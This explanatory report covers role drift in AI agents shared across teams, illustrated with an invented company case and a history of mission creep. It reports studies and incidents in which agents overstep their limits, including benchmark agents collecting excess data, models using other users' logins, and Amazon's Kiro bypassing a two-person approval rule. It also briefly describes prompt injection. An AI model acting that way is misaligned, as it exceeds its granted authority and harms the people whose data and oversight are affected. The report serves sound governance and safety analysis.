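# Role drift in AI agents shared by several teams in one organization

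## What is a shared workplace agent, and what is role drift?

A shared workplace agent is an AI system that several teams in one organization instruct and use, usually through a chat channel or an internal library of agents. Role drift is the growing gap between the role someone approved for the agent and the role it actually performs. It results from many small changes rather than a single decision. Role drift became a practical concern in 2026, when the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each released agents meant for teams.

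An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, a language model can answer a question, but it cannot open a file or send a message. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a search function, access to the company's email or a place to run code. The model reads the task and writes out which tool to use and with what input. The software runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to pick the next step. This loop continues until the work is finished or needs a person's approval.

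The agent's memory holds notes from earlier tasks, and its standing instructions hold rules for later ones. When somebody adds a note or a rule, the software adds that text to the model's input the next time it runs, without changing the model itself. Anyone who can write to the memory or standing instructions can therefore change what the agent does without programming.

A personal assistant can have all of these parts and still serve only one person. For example, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes "dots" as proactive assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities for their user, such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill. If two of the user's wishes conflict, the user can decide between them, but a shared agent often has no single person who can settle conflicts. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) uses the term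 "multiplayer agents" for AI models that work with many people at the same time, in the places where the work happens, and have their own memory, skills and login credentials.

### Two products

OpenAI released workspace agents as a research preview on 22 April 2026. In the launch version, as presented in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), an employee describes a job in ordinary words, ChatGPT turns the description into an agent with steps and tools, and colleagues use that same agent in ChatGPT or in Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent runs on remote servers, so it can work on a schedule while its users are away. One of OpenAI's own agents checks employees' software requests against company policy and files tickets with the IT department. Another gathers product feedback from Slack, support channels and public forums and turns it into prioritized tickets.

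OpenAI promoted agents that customers could "build once, improve through use, then share or duplicate for new workflows". Someone can adapt a duplicate to another task without changing the original agent's role, but an improvement changes the agent that everybody uses.

The preview ended on 22 May, the general availability date in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. OpenAI has since let more people edit an agent. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, some colleagues may only chat with the agent and view its configuration, while others may also rewrite its instructions and publish new versions. A single owner controls permissions and deletion. The owner can give editing rights to a whole group, such as the support department, and anyone who later joins that group automatically gets the same rights. The number of people who can rewrite the agent's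 instructions may therefore grow without any action by the owner. However, editors cannot make other people editors, and they can review and restore earlier versions.

In late September OpenAI added two related products for enterprise customers. Employees can now mention @ChatGPT in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel, and "team tasks" let authorized colleagues jointly maintain the instructions for a recurring job. OpenAI argues that with team tasks, upkeep no longer depends on one person. This helps when somebody leaves the company, but it also makes it more likely that no one is accountable for the task.

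Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026. An administrator adds Claude, Anthropic's model, to chosen Slack channels and decides which tools and data it can access in each. Anyone in the channel can then type @Claude and give it a task (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). One Claude serves the whole channel. It keeps notes on the channel's work and can schedule tasks for itself. If its "ambient" setting is on, it also raises matters without being asked and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Anthropic reported at launch that its internal version created 65% of its product team's code. According to Quartz, Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, said that many of the capabilities had existed before, and that the product was powerful because people could tag it as they would a coworker.

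In an example of this sharing from Anthropic's documentation, Jordan asks Claude which launch preparations are still open. Four minutes later, Sam replies in the same thread to ask for last week's vendor quotes as well, and Claude adds them to the work already under way. Sam doesn't need Jordan's permission because a running task is open to everyone in the thread.

Instructions can also outlast the task. If a user writes "remember for this channel: reports go out as tables", Claude saves the rule and applies it later. Anthropic suggests similar rules, such as keeping replies to three sentences unless someone asks for detail. These are harmless, but a rule about what to tell customers would be saved the same way. According to Anthropic, anyone in the channel can read, change or delete what Claude has saved there, and the notes are tied to the channel, not to a person. Claude also saves some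 facts without being asked. Anthropic warns that entries only weeks old can describe an owner or a convention that no longer exists, so it recommends reviewing them regularly and suggests doing so weekly.

Claude Tag has changed less since its launch than OpenAI's product has. It is still in beta and works only in Slack. It was due to replace Anthropic's older Slack app on 3 August, according to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* One addition lets members allow Claude to use their personal connections to other services for their own requests in a channel, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*. Otherwise, Claude works in channels through its own accounts, as Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes.

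Whether one team's instructions reach another team depends on the setup. At launch, Anthropic stressed that a Claude set up for sales would not pass memories to one set up for engineering, and notes from a private channel stay in that channel. But Claude also keeps "workspace notes". It can add to them while working in a public channel, and it then consults them everywhere in the workspace, even in private channels, so one team's convention can reach a team that had no part in it. All of this comes from the vendors' own accounts of what their products allow, which show that several teams can assign work to one agent but not how often they do.

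### An invented example

The following case is invented. A software company deploys one agent, and over ten months five teams add to its work.

| Month | Team | What the team does | Why it looks reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineering | Deploys the agent to summarise bug tickets | Tickets are long, and a poor summary costs little |
| 2 | Support | Has it draft replies to customers | The agent already reads the tickets that customers ask about |
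| 4 | Sales | Links the customer database and asks the agent to mention upcoming features | Replies fit the customer better, and buyers want to hear what is coming |
| 7 | Legal | Forbids any statement about unreleased features | A customer may treat such a statement as a promise |
| 9 | Personnel | Asks for tickets closed per engineer, for use in performance reviews | The figures are already in the ticket system |
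| 10 | Support | Tells the agent to answer every customer question in full | Customers have complained about partial answers |

A manager would probably agree to any one of these rows alone, but some of them conflict. Sales wants the agent to mention upcoming features and legal forbids it, and both instructions now apply because nobody removed the sales instruction in month 7. The rule support adds in month 10 also conflicts with legal's, which forbids a full answer when a customer asks for a feature's release date.

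Other combinations are harder to spot because no two instructions contradict each other. Bug tickets tend to contain blunt internal remarks about faults, including security faults. That was fine while only engineers read the summaries, but by month 10 the same agent writes to customers, has access to the customer database, and is instructed to answer in full. The personnel request gives engineers a reason to split one bug into several small tickets, because closed tickets now count in performance reviews, and this makes the summaries that support relies on less useful. A change of verb may also matter. In month 2 the agent was told to "draft" replies, which implies that a support worker read them before they went out. In month 10 it is told to "answer", and it is unclear whether anyone still reads the replies first.

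The six additions make fifteen possible pairs, and nobody in the company had the job of reviewing any of them. An administrator would have reviewed some of the individual steps. In Claude Tag, for instance, an administrator has to add a channel's connection to a customer database. But the administrator in month 4 would have seen only a sales team's sensible request for one connection, and could not have foreseen what would happen in months 7 to 10. Nobody proposed in month 0 that one agent should read internal fault reports, hold customer records, write to customers and supply figures for staff reviews. If someone had, legal, security and personnel would all have wanted a say, and the company might well have built two or three agents instead.

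### The terms

A *shared agent* is one deployed AI agent, with its own tools and memory, that several teams in the same organization instruct. The agent in the example becomes one in month 2. Until then it is engineering's tool, however many engineers use it. A *principal* is a person or group that an agent acts for and whose instructions carry authority for it. In month 0 the agent's principal is engineering, or the company with engineering speaking for it. By month 10 five teams have given it instructions, and it is no longer obvious which of them count as principals, or on which matters.

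A *standing instruction* is an instruction in the agent's configuration or memory that applies to later tasks until someone removes it. Legal's ban and support's rule about full answers are both standing instructions. A *mandate* is a task or area of work that someone has given the agent, along with the instructions and permissions that go with it. The mandate from sales consists of the request to mention upcoming features and the link to the customer database. The distinction matters for cleanup because someone could delete the request and leave the link in place.

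The *owner* is the person or team responsible for the agent's configuration, permissions and retirement. OpenAI and Anthropic use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's product, the owner is the account that can manage permissions and delete the agent. In Anthropic's, an Owner is someone with top administrative rights in the customer's organization. Either may have these rights without being expected to answer for what the agent does.

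A *charter* is a written statement, approved by a named owner, of what the agent is for, whom it serves and what it may not do. For month 0 it could be two sentences long. Similarly, Anthropic says its own teams write rosters that list what each person and agent is responsible for, and descriptions of each agent's role and scope.

Role drift is a gap between an agent's approved role and the role it performs, so a role can grow without drifting. Anthropic's teams widen an agent's scope one type of task at a time, after repeated successes, and one group of agents eventually handled 500 bug fixes independently. If someone with the authority to approve each expansion does so after considering the whole role, the approved role grows with the performed one and no gap opens. Drift can also happen without a bad outcome. The agent in the example had drifted by month 4, perhaps to everyone's satisfaction.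 If nobody wrote a charter, the approved role is at best whatever the first team asked for, and the size of the gap is a matter of opinion.

### Three problems that resemble role drift

*Authorization drift* occurs when an agent exceeds its permissions during a single task with no attacker involved, for example by opening payroll records when asked to summarise a ticket. The agent in the invented example never does this. Sales arranged its access to the customer database and support asked for the full answers, so a log of its actions could show ten months of permitted behaviour.

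Outsiders can also plant instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its users. OpenAI describes built-in safeguards that help its agents keep to their instructions when they process such content. Those safeguards do little to prevent role drift. In role drift, every instruction comes from a well-meaning employee who was entitled to use the agent, so even a filter that perfectly separated insiders from outsiders would have allowed all six additions.

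Finally, in a long conversation, a language model's early instructions may have less and less effect on its replies. This comes from how the model handles long text, and starting a new conversation usually fixes it, but role drift can continue across conversations. In Claude Tag, the session that handles a channel's top-level messages ends after about an hour without activity, and a new one replaces it. Anthropic notes that this doesn't affect the channel's memory. The new session starts with an empty conversation but still has every standing instruction saved for the channel that nobody has deleted.

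## How does the role change when nobody decides to change it?

An agent's role can drift in at least six ways. People add instructions more often than they remove them. The person who knew why an instruction was there leaves the company. Someone copies the agent, along with its old instructions, for a new purpose. Tools and data that one task needed stay connected after the task ends. The agent remembers one team's habits and applies them to another team's work. An agent allowed to suggest its own tasks needs only a colleague's agreement to widen its role.

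The evidence is stronger for some causes of role drift than for others. Researchers have measured how instruction files grow in public software projects and, in laboratory tests, how one user's conventions spoil another user's results. The evidence on leftover access comes from simulations, a benchmark on a related problem and a collection of incidents. Copying, self-proposed work and departing owners could plausibly change an agent's role, given how the products work, but the evidence for them is indirect. None of the studies described below followed one workplace agent through months of use by several teams.

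### Instructions that nobody removes

In the invented example, the sales team's instruction stayed in place after legal's ban. Adding a rule takes one sentence and helps the person who adds it. To remove one, someone has to find out who wanted it and what might go wrong without it, and that person rarely gains much from the work.

Software developers tend to add standing instructions for coding agents more often than they delete them. They keep these instructions in text files next to a project's code, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the agent loads the file at the start of each session. The project's version history preserves every change. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public projects. The median change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for every type of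 file. The researchers also read 100 randomly chosen changes made after a file's creation. They found new instructions in 66 of them and recorded deleted instructions only 19 times.

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 individual instructions across 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file rose by 226% on average over its recorded life, and the median file ended with 39. Two-thirds of instruction losses came in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. The files then started growing again. In 52 files that Chakrabarti compared before and after a first rewrite, growth sped up from 2.8% to 4.8% per change.

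Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and so don't dare to delete it. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If instructions mostly went out of date, people should delete old ones more often than new ones. Chakrabarti tested the explanation by having one language model maintain a list of instructions for another. In each round, the maintaining model saw which requirements the other model had failed to meet and could edit the list. The lists ended up 211% longer than a reference list when the maintaining model had no notes on the reasons for each instruction, but 1.4% longer when it had them, and the model following the shorter lists did equally well. In a shorter version of the experiment, notes taken from unrelated tasks also kept the lists short, but the second model met fewer of the requirements. The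 notes on reasons apparently helped because the maintaining model could use them to tell which instructions it could safely remove.

Most instructions in real files have no recorded reason. Chakrabarti found one for only 0.9% of instructions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular projects in which 74% of directives to agents came without a reason. The census presumably used a looser definition of a reason.

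Some files don't grow at all. In the *Agent READMEs* collection, between 33% and 41% of the files, depending on the coding tool, had at most one recorded change. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which most rule files for Cursor, an AI code editor, stayed the same after creation. The two large studies are also not fully independent, because Chakrabarti started from the list of projects that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had compiled. It is safest to conclude only that once people start maintaining an instruction file, they mostly add to it. Nobody knows whether the saved rules of a workplace agent grow at the same speed. They may well grow faster, since adding a rule takes a single chat message.

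### An owner who leaves

Suppose the engineering manager who set up the agent in the example leaves in month 6. When legal adds its ban a month later, nobody has the job of asking which older instructions the ban replaces. The agent keeps running after the manager leaves because it runs on remote servers and may have its own accounts, so nothing prompts the company to appoint a new owner.

Chakrabarti's data offer some indirect support, though the study didn't track departures. Authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as they deleted other people's, so when an owner leaves, the person most likely to clean up the instructions may be gone. But the difference is modest, and most instructions survive even while their authors are around. Chakrabarti also estimated that half of the reasons behind a project's instructions are lost after about three further changes to the file.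 The estimate is based on deletion patterns, not on asking people what they remembered. If it is roughly right, an owner who stays for years may still be unable to explain most of what the agent has been told.

### Copies

Suppose support duplicates the example agent in month 11, as OpenAI's product allows, to answer questions from resellers. The copy starts with the instruction from sales, the ban from legal and the rule about full answers, although nobody chose them with resellers in mind. If legal later rewrites its ban in the original, the copy keeps the old version. The company now has to resolve the same conflict twice, and the people who know about the first agent may not know about the second.

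The nearest evidence concerns an agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work. According to the summary of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), current models resisted ordinary pressure to abandon their goal but drifted when given the record of a weaker agent's earlier work. This suggests that old material can pull a capable model off its task, which matters most for copies that include memory or past conversations. The experiment doesn't show how a model would handle a copied list of instructions.

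### Access that outlives its task

If sales stopped using the agent in month 8, somebody might delete the team's instruction, but the customer database would stay connected until an administrator disconnected it. Disconnecting it might break another team's work, and leaving it connected causes no visible problems.

According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies grant employees access by job role because nobody could reset each person's permissions for every task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that individually reasonable additions to an agent's access can add up to more than it should have.

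*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this leftover access at each step of a task. For example, an agent might read a file, change a setting and then send a message. If it receives each permission only when needed but never loses one, it can still read files and change settings while sending the message, which counts as two leftover permissions at that step. The researchers added up these counts over every step of 12 simulated workflows. Granting permissions on demand, instead of all at the start, halved total unnecessary access from an average of 26 to 13. But the part left over after use was 13 either way, and only taking permissions back removed it.

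These results follow from the rules the researchers programmed, so they don't measure how much leftover access real companies have. But they do show that even if an administrator checked every new connection before granting it, as Claude Tag requires, the agent would still accumulate access it no longer needs.

Leftover access does harm only if the agent, or someone misusing the agent, uses that access. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents go beyond what a task requires when nothing stops them. Its Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks, each designed to have one way to finish within bounds and several tempting ways to overstep. In one case, a user asks for a follow-up email. The contact record supplied with the request is enough, but the agent can also look through private customer history and search a manager's mailbox.

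For each task, the designers listed the tool calls that would overstep the agent's role. A program compares every call the agent makwith that list, by tool name and inputs, and a single match marks the whole run as drift. A language model separately judges whether the agent completed the task. It receives a record that omits the overstepping calls, so that the extra material doesn't improve the verdict.

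The researchers analysed 25,207 runs by 13 models. The most capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five models from the Qwen family, completed more than 90% of the tasks and drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Their most common form of drift was collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. Weaker models drifted less, partly because they did less overall. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, drifted in 3% of runs but completed only 27% of the tasks.

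Drift was rarely the only way to succeed. On 86% of the tasks, at least one run completed the work without overstepping. That threshold is easy to meet with up to 32 runs per task, and on the average task only about a third of runs were both successful and free of drift. Still, models completed just 35 tasks exclusively by drifting.

The rates don't describe ordinary work, because the designers built the tasks to tempt models into overstepping. A task passed the automatic check only if trial models overstepped in at least two of eight runs, although a person reviewed the tasks that kept failing. The boundaries are also partly the designers' opinion. A human auditor looked at 20 tasks and found that none of the users' requests explicitly forbade the shortcut, so a model had to infer from professional norms that it was off limits. The auditor also judged that only 14 had a fully workable way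 to do the task without overstepping.

The benchmark's main limitation for studying role drift is that each test covers one user and one session, not months of use. It does support the narrower claim that capable models often use whatever access they have if it looks helpful. An agent that still has access to the customer database from month 4 may therefore consult it in month 10 for a task unrelated to sales.

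### Memory that crosses teams

Suppose an engineer tells the agent early on to count duplicate tickets as closed. The rule makes sense for tracking a backlog, and the agent saves it. In month 9, personnel asks for the number of tickets each engineer has closed. The agent applies the saved rule, and whoever tidied up the most duplicates looks the most productive. The figures look normal, so nobody in personnel has a reason to question them.

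Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the user who introduced them, and gave each to an agent whose memory or conversation history several users shared. Another user then made a related request that the agent handled correctly when it hadn't seen the convention. In a simulated Slack workspace, for instance, one user and the agent agree that #general is only for official announcements, so some meeting notes go to #random. Later, a different user asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general, but the agent posts it in #random.

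The convention changed the result in 57% of the Slack runs, and in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases. On the second database, nearly all the failures were wrong answers that looked right. The researchers also had a language model remove local conventions before the agent saved anything. This cut the Slack rate to 6%, but the hospital rates only to 41% and 33%. In the hospital runs, the memory also held program code from earlier answers, and a convention could remain in the code after the model had deleted it from the text.

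To measure these rates, the researchers deliberately chose conventions that would cause errors, then chose related requests to come after them. An office would see such combinations less often. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Newer models did better in some conditions. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with saved logins instead of conventions. One shared memory held 763 logins from 99 simulated users. For 85% of the apps a task required, the notes retrieved for the agent included somebody else's login. Yet when the notes had their ordinary wording, Sonnet used somebody else's login in none of 30 runs, and DeepSeek Flash did so in at most 3 of 60.

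But when the researchers removed the user's own login and presented another person's as if it were the user's, each of the seven models used it in at least 28 of 35 runs. Naming the login's owner in the note prevented nearly all of this misuse. Adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Much of the misuse returned when the note named the wrong person.

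Labels may work less well for conventions. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes agents that followed another user's naming rules for code or taste for business-class flights, even though the software labelled whose preferences these were and the agents' instructions gave priority to the current user's. One difference is that a login belongs to one account, whereas a rule about what counts as "closed" may be meant for everybody. Claude Tag's channel notes suit conventions that a whole channel shares, while its workspace notes are riskier.

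### Work the agent suggests

Suppose the example agent can raise matters unprompted, as Claude Tag can. With the ticket figures from month 9, it might offer to remind engineers whose tickets have been open longest. Someone in personnel replies "good idea", and the agent is now chasing staff about their work. That person agreed only to one suggestion in a chat thread, probably without considering what else the agent does.

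*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes refining a task from drifting away from it. An agent that updates a related security library while fixing a login bug is refining its task. If it then speeds up unrelated database queries, it has drifted. This distinction works less well for a series of steps than for a single one, because each step can be closely related to the last while the final one is far from the original task. For example, an agent that summarises tickets might start listing the old ones, then reminding the engineers responsible, and perhaps ranking those engineers. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical work on proactive agents, also warns that an agent's behaviour may gradually move outside its mandate as its memory and priorities adapt.

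The Authorization Drift Benchmark provides a little evidence that models widen tasks without being asked. Agents in its tests sometimes extended the task or kept working past its intended end, mostly in the second half of a run. The benchmark doesn't cover suggestions that a user accepts, which is how tasks would usually widen in a workplace.

### Incidents from deployed agents

Reported incidents can show whether agents drift outside the laboratory. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents. They searched these for agents, removed duplicates and excluded cases in which no deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people, which left 695 incidents. Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these and grouped the descriptions. The team then revised the groups over more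 than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 types of failure. To check the types, the same two researchers classified 139 incidents independently, and they mostly agreed.

Two of the types resemble role drift. In *accumulated behavioural drift*, which Wang and colleagues found in 56 incidents, an agent moves away from its intended role, or from what its user currently wants, over repeated interactions. In *overextension of delegated authority*, which they found in 44, permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend to others. An incident can belong to several types, so these counts may overlap.

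The closest case to a shared agent is an office vending business that a Claude agent ran for three weeks. Its customers talked it into lower prices and free goods until the business went broke, though perhaps no single request looked ruinous.

In the best-known case of overextended authority, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025 when it was assigned to fix a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. The engineer had that access for their own role, not for Kiro's task. This case differs from role drift, however, because Kiro gained the authority in one step rather than many.

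The 56 cases are 8% of the incidents in this collection, but neither figure is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The definition of an agent is broad, and in about two-thirds of the incidents a person was involved at every step, as with an ordinary chatbot. The search also missed cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. Slow changes inside a company are probably underrepresented, because journalists are more likely to hear about a deleted database than about an agent that has gradually taken on too much. The incidents do show that deployed agents sometimes use authority beyond its original purpose, but none of the examples that Wang and colleagues describe under the two headings involves several teams adding work to one agent.

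### Why review falls behind

A company could catch much of this by reviewing the agent's mandates together, but each new mandate has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so the number of pairs that might conflict grows much faster than the number of mandates. With *n* mandates there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The agent in the example has five mandates by month 9, which make ten pairs, and ten mandates would make forty-five.

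The table also counts groups of three, because some problems appear only when three things combine, as with the internal remarks about security faults in the example. The table's last row uses the 39 instructions in Chakrabarti's median file.

| Mandates or instructions | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 39 | 741 | 9,139 |

Most of these combinations are harmless, and an experienced reviewer could quickly dismiss many of them. But companies tend to review additions one at a time, so ten reviews cover all ten mandates but may not cover any of the forty-five pairs.

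Chakrabarti points out that removing instructions safely is even harder. Two instructions may do the same job, so deleting either one changes nothing but deleting both causes a failure. To be certain which instructions are unnecessary, someone would have to test every subset, or about 550 billion subsets for 39 instructions. Recording why each instruction exists makes most of those tests unnecessary.

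A reviewer also needs to know what the agent is meant to do. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues closely read a sample of 332 instruction files, and only 24% had anything in the category covering the agent's role and behaviour. Without a written role, a reviewer could check all forty-five pairs for contradictions and still not know whether the agent should be doing the work.

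## What do studies of mission creep show?

*Mission creep* is the gradual growth of an organization's or operation's tasks beyond its original purpose. Long before AI agents existed, organizations took on work in this way without anyone approving the whole. Researchers have offered several explanations. Governments and other sponsors give new tasks to a body because it already exists, staff widen their own remit, and people keep following a rule after they have lost sight of its purpose. Pressure from sponsors matters most for AI agents, because sponsors can add a task with almost no effort.

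Most of the evidence comes from case histories, and researchers tend to choose organizations that have visibly expanded beyond their original purpose. These cases can show how mission creep happens but not how common it is.

### Somalia and the origin of the term

American newspapers began writing about "mission creep" in 1993, during the military operation in Somalia. President George H. W. Bush had sent troops there in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine. The Heritage Foundation's 1993 commentary *Time to Pull Out of Somalia* dates the end of that limited mission to 26 March 1993, when the UN Security Council passed Resolution 814. A UN force with a broader mandate to enforce peace took over in May. By summer, US troops were back in combat, helping the UN hunt for the faction leader Mohammed Aideed, and the mission ended in failure. An interview from ADST's collection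 of American diplomats' recollections describes the change as "one mission sliding into another".

*Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) defined mission creep as an "unconscious expansion" of the troops' role, citing Somalia as an example. But that expansion was partly deliberate, since the Security Council had voted for the broader mandate. The problem was that US forces left before the UN force was fully staffed. People therefore use the term both for growth that nobody decided on and for growth that somebody approved without providing the means. A company whose agent has taken on too much would need to know which kind of growth occurred. If nobody decided on it, someone has to review the agent's role. If the company approved the role but left nobody time to supervise it, another review won't help much.

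### Sponsors add tasks to a body that already exists

The World Bank made its first loans in the 1940s for postwar reconstruction, then lent for railways, ports and power plants in poorer countries. By 2001 its work also included emergency lending after the Asian financial crisis, rebuilding in the Balkans, AIDS programmes in Africa, protecting biodiversity and fighting corruption. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, traced this growth in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001).

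In Einhorn's account, the Bank responded to each setback or criticism by taking on more work. Its staff concluded from failed projects in Africa that development needed education and strong institutions, so the Bank took on both. Critics faulted it for neglecting the environment in the 1980s and civil society in the 1990s, and it added work in both areas. The governments that own the Bank passed on many of these demands. UN conferences also produced lists of goals that development bodies were expected to adopt. The Bank attracted these demands because it had expert staff and strong finances, which every interested party wanted to use for its own purposes. The Bank rarely dropped a task, because each programme had supporters who resisted change.

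Bank staff justified the additions by describing social goals as inputs to economic growth. This was easy because almost anything worthwhile can be described that way. They argued, for example, that Pakistan should educate girls because this would bring the highest economic returns. Courts help markets work, so judicial reform could also count as development. Einhorn accepted that law and economics are connected but did not think this was a reason for a bank to reform courts when a body staffed by lawyers and judges could do it. When the support team in the invented example had the agent draft replies to customers, it reasoned much as Bank staff did.

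The additions also made the Bank harder to use. A borrower might have to show how a loan would affect poverty, gender disparities and the environment, and meet rules on procurement and financial management. Each requirement had a purpose, but Einhorn judged that together they raised the cost of borrowing to discouraging levels.

Einhorn was arguing for reform, and the history in the essay shows that sponsors were not the only cause. The Bank's president, Robert McNamara, called in 1973 for eradicating poverty by the end of the century, and the Bank's researchers kept finding new things that development required. Still, the shareholder governments could have refused. Einhorn wanted them to set a more modest agenda, but they seem not to have done so. *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still attributes mission creep partly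 to shareholders' changing priorities. It notes that in 2023 the Bank's president divided the mission into five categories and 18 subcategories.

Sponsors may also choose a body for a task because nothing better is available. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore give the example of UN peacekeepers, who were soldiers trained to stand between two national armies that had agreed to their presence. The UN sent them into civil conflicts because it had nothing else in sufficient numbers. According to some observers, the peacekeepers brought the equipment and habits of their old job and were more aggressive than the new one required.

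### Staff widen their own remit

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, grew largely through the efforts of its own leaders. Governments created it in December 1950 to give refugees legal protection. They guaranteed it no money for material aid, which the United States didn't want it to provide. It started with 33 staff and could help only people who had fled their countries before 1951.

In *UNHCR's Origins and Early History* (2017), Loescher describes how the first high commissioners got past these limits. Gerrit van Heuven Goedhart persuaded the UN General Assembly to let the agency raise funds. When refugees fled Hungary in 1956, the agency's lawyers argued that it could help them because the causes of the crisis predated 1951. Loescher treats this argument as a legal justification for help the agency wanted to give for other reasons.

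Hungary then became a precedent. In 1957 Tunisia asked for help with 85,000 refugees from Algeria, which France then ruled. France objected, as did some of the agency's senior advisers, who wanted to finish the work in Europe. The high commissioner, Auguste Lindt, feared that the agency would look discriminatory if it turned Algerians away after accepting Hungarians without individual checks. Lindt prevailed, and in 1959 the General Assembly let the agency decide which further groups to assist. The agency's annual programme spending rose from $3–4 million in the early 1960s to $69 million in 1975.

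Barnett and Finnemore doubt that officials' desire for bigger budgets, a well-known explanation, is enough to explain why organizations expand. Many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations. In their later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), they point instead to vague mandates. Staff have to turn a broad mission statement into working procedures, they meet problems that the founders did not foresee, and they often have strong views about good policy. Loescher's history fits this explanation fairly well, although Lindt also wanted to confirm the agency's position as the leading body for refugees.

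### Rules outlive their purpose

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described *goal displacement*, in which following a rule stops being a means to an end and becomes an end in itself. Barnett and Finnemore suggest that this happened with the elections the UN holds after wars. Elections are one way to help a country towards a peaceful and stable government, but they also show that an operation has succeeded and can finish. Officials have therefore held them even when the evidence suggested that it was too early or that voting might do harm. In Bosnia, the results ratified the ethnic cleansing that the UN and outside powers had intervened to prevent.

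Existing data can displace goals in a similar way. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer of the World Bank who found that staff kept their existing data collection and drew up development goals from whatever it produced, rather than setting goals first and then collecting the data they needed. In the invented example, personnel asks for tickets closed per engineer partly because the figures are already in the ticket system.

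Organizations can also keep a rule on paper while repeated exceptions replace it in practice. Barnett and Finnemore take the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Officials consider a small exception to a safety rule and accept the risk. They repeat the exception, and it eventually becomes normal procedure. After enough staff have left, nobody may remember that it was once thought dangerous.

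Before 1980, UNHCR insisted that refugees should return home only when the return was safe and voluntary. Over the following years, its officials began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as building peace, and involuntary returns became more common. Barnett and Finnemore offer this as an illustration, and they knew of no study that had tested the idea in an international organization. The General Assembly voted on much of UNHCR's growth, but if Barnett and Finnemore are right, the agency's central rule weakened as exceptions accumulated.

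### Function creep

*Function creep* is the gradual use of a data system for purposes other than the one it was set up for. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defines it as a change in a data system's proper job that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The system comes to do a different kind of job, but the change looks like more of the same. In a seminar summary of the work, Koops says function creep differs from innovation because people haven't acknowledged how much the system is changing, and so haven't had the discussion that such a change requires.

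The US Social Security number is a well-documented case of mission creep. The government created it in 1936 only to track workers' earnings for Social Security benefits, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009). In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it in any new system of records that identified people. According to the Social Security Administration's *Report to Congress on Options for Enhancing the Social Security Card*, little happened for nearly two decades because agencies had little incentive to change how they kept records. Then the Civil Service Commission adopted the number for federal employees in 1961, and the tax authority followed in 1962. Other federal and state bodies later adopted it, as did private companies.

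The Privacy Act of 1974 put some limits on forcing people to disclose their Social Security numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number*. The number still became the de facto national ID, and AARP's *The 9-Digit Number That Changed America's Identity* calls it a potent tool for scammers. It was worth stealing once its use had expanded from tracking earnings to opening bank accounts.

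None of these adoptions was secret, and each probably looked like a sensible way to avoid creating another number. Adoption was slow at first, even after a presidential order, because changing the records was more trouble than it was worth. That difficulty had been limiting function creep, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

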